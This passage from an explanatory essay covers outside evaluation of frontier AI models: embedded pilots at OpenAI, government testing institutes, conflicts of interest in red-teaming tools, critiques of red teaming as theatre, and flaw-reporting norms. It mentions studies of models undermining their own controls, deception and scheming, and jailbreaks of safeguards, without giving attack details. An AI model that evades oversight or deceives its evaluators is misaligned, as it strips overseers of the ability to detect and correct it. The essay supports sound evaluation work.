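The terms of embedded evaluations vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look at training, tests and OpenAI's own use of the models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. This assignment is unusual and useful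 because it examines OpenAI's tests instead of adding another test of the model.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of this. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. That claim is plausible, mainly because the accord does not specify what an outside evaluation must include.

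The pilot is more valuable than its length suggests because Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses access to something important, Apollo can tell readers. Without that right, readers could not tell whether Apollo had found nothing or had not been allowed to look. A company that hires an outside tester could put the same right in the contract at almost no cost.

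Apollo has also worked with OpenAI before, to test its methods for preventing models from scheming. Earlier cooperation helps evaluators know where to look, which is the strongest argument for inside testing, but it also gives them a relationship they may not want to damage. Financial auditors face the same problem, and the conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in OpenAI's protocols suggest the company has at least considered it.

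The pilot mainly concerns alignment, meaning whether models pursue what their developers intend. Separately, OpenAI says that outside testers and human experts used varied approaches to look for gaps in GPT-5.6's safeguards before its release. The company says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, repairs the gap and tests again. The UK AI Security Institute's testers kept finding new jailbreaks even after the best one from OpenAI's own automated attacker had stopped working. This is perhaps the clearest case of outsiders finding something that a very large internal search had missed. Microsoft brings in outsiders through an alliance with universities and regional experts, announced in July, but it picks its partners too.

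### Government testers

A government institute has no product to sell and doesn't need a developer's repeat business, which should make it more independent than a paid auditor. The US Commerce Department signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

But governments have their own interests. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the department. An administration that has staked its reputation on an accord with six companies might not welcome a report that one of them is doing badly. The story doesn't show that anyone changed a result.

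*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some non-profit evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The criticism implies that these evaluators would find too many flaws, whereas testers are usually suspected of finding too few. Every tester has interests, so it helps to use testers whose interests differ. If a paid auditor, a government institute and a non-profit worried about AI risk all report the same flaw, there is little reason to attribute the finding to any one sponsor's interests.

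Independence also doesn't guarantee competence. AISI is independent of the developers, yet its tests let agents attack real people. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor who falls behind will miss things the developer's own staff would have seen.

### Suppliers that sell both the attack and the defence

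Most companies will buy a testing tool rather than work with an embedded evaluator, so the supplier's interests can affect the test. In 2026 OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes a widely used open-source tool for attacking AI applications before release. Customers can use the tool on models from any developer, including OpenAI's competitors.

If the furniture company's assistant runs on an OpenAI model, the company may now be testing it with a tool that OpenAI owns. OpenAI has good reasons to want the tool to work, since it learns about weaknesses in its products and customers who suffer a break-in may leave. Unintended bias is more likely than sabotage. OpenAI decides which attacks the tool includes by default, which model judges them and which features its engineers improve first, and most customers never change the defaults. The tool could therefore become best at finding the kinds of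 failure that OpenAI already knows about, even if nobody deliberately weakens a test of OpenAI's models.

The open code is a real protection because outsiders can read the tests, add their own and compare results across different developers' models. But a customer who uses the default judge still depends on its verdicts, and outsiders can't tell from the code which attacks the engineers decided not to write.

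Products that combine attack and defence create a more direct conflict of interest. AWS's Continuum, for example, includes automatic repair in the same loop as its testing, which shortens the time that a flaw stays open. But the supplier earns money when the attack finds problems that its own defence can solve. It has less reason to look for problems that would require a competitor's product, and little reason to show that its own defence has failed. Such a tool could therefore exaggerate some weaknesses and overlook others, so a customer can't correct for the bias just by trusting the tool less.

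Financial regulation restricts the human version of this arrangement. The Commission bars a threat intelligence provider's team from doing defensive work for a bank while it is working on that bank's test. It also excludes external testers who work for a provider that is doing such defensive work at the same time. These rules cover people and services, so a bank could probably buy an attack agent and a detection product from one supplier without breaking them.

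The furniture company can't afford a bank's arrangements, but it can copy the cheaper parts. The finance director, who doesn't run the network, could choose the scope with the head of IT and receive the report directly. The company could decide before the test which results it will pass on, and keep a list of every test it starts, including those it abandons. An outside tester could run every third test with a different tool. Someone unconnected with the supplier could also spend an afternoon planting a few faults and checking which ones the tool reports. The company would learn more about the tool from that check than from the sales material.

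### Red teaming as "security theater"

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, asked whether such tests make AI safer or are mainly "security theater", visible precautions that reassure people but do little to reduce risk. They studied six published exercises from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the DEF CON conference, surveyed the research literature, and read the comments that companies and others had sent to NIST on the subject.

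They found little agreement on what red teaming was for or how to tell whether it had succeeded. Many exercises had aims as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour. The organisers hoped this would produce varied attacks, but testers with limited time often returned to the same areas, where they could easily succeed, and might not try harder attacks. Exercises with experts explored other risks in more depth, and those that used language models as attackers depended on classifiers trained to recognise certain kinds of offence. In each case, the choice of team partly determined the findings.

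Publication was just as uneven. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one organisation released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Some organisations withheld the details as too sensitive. This can be justified, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell a thorough test from a superficial one. Feffer and colleagues concluded that companies and officials were offering red teaming as an answer to every safety concern, and that this came close to theatre.

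Feffer and colleagues make a narrower charge than their paper's title suggests. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively behind closed doors, but they object to treating the fact that a test took place as proof of safety. Much of what has happened since then also counts against the broader charge that red teaming is theatre. For example, Microsoft repaired 16 Windows flaws that MDASH had helped its engineers find, and those repairs protect users however Microsoft describes its testing.

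Automation nevertheless makes it easier to run red teaming for show. A company can run ten thousand attacks overnight and advertise the number, even if they are all versions of one attack. OpenAI's figure of 700,000 GPU hours likewise measures effort, and is informative only alongside results, such as the share of hacking tasks that an attacker could still complete with the safeguards on.

Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, the organisers should state which version of the system they are testing, which threat they have in mind and how much risk they would accept. They should also explain how they chose the testers, how many came from outside, what incentives the testers had and what blind spots the team might share. Afterwards, they should report the time, money and computing power they used, who will see the findings,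 and who is responsible for fixing the problems found. The researchers wrote the question about blind spots for teams of people, but it applies equally well to a team of models.

Answering even a good list of questions can become a formality. Feffer and colleagues cite an earlier argument that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who feel audited may share less about possible weaknesses. This complicates the White House accord, which relies on auditors. A developer's engineers might speak more freely to a colleague who wants to break their system than to an outsider who will report to the board. A company can reduce the problem by letting the red team work informally with the engineers and asking the auditor to check whether the company fixed what the red team found.

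### Reports from people nobody hired

In all these arrangements, the owner, or at best a regulator, decides who may test. Ordinary software security also relies on uninvited outsiders, who find a flaw, tell the company privately and publish it once the company has had time to fix it. AI developers have been slower to adopt such customs, partly because people disagree about what counts as a flaw in a model.

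The 2024 DEF CON event was an attempt to develop them. According to CSET, the previous year's contest had rewarded single prompts that made several models misbehave. In 2024 the organisers instead had participants practise reporting where one model fell short of its documentation. A developer can't easily dismiss such a report as a matter of taste, since it shows that the model departs from the developer's own description.

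*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared system for sending each report to every developer it might affect. A shared system suits AI particularly well because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on similar ones. At present, a researcher might tell one developer and leave the others exposed.

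Volunteers have their own biases. They attack systems that are famous, accessible and interesting to them, so the furniture company's assistant may never attract any. They also can't see source code or internal logs. And someone has to check every report, which was slow at DEF CON. If outsiders start sending in what their AI attackers find, a developer will need reports whose findings a program can reproduce. Otherwise, the useful ones may go unread among thousands of others.
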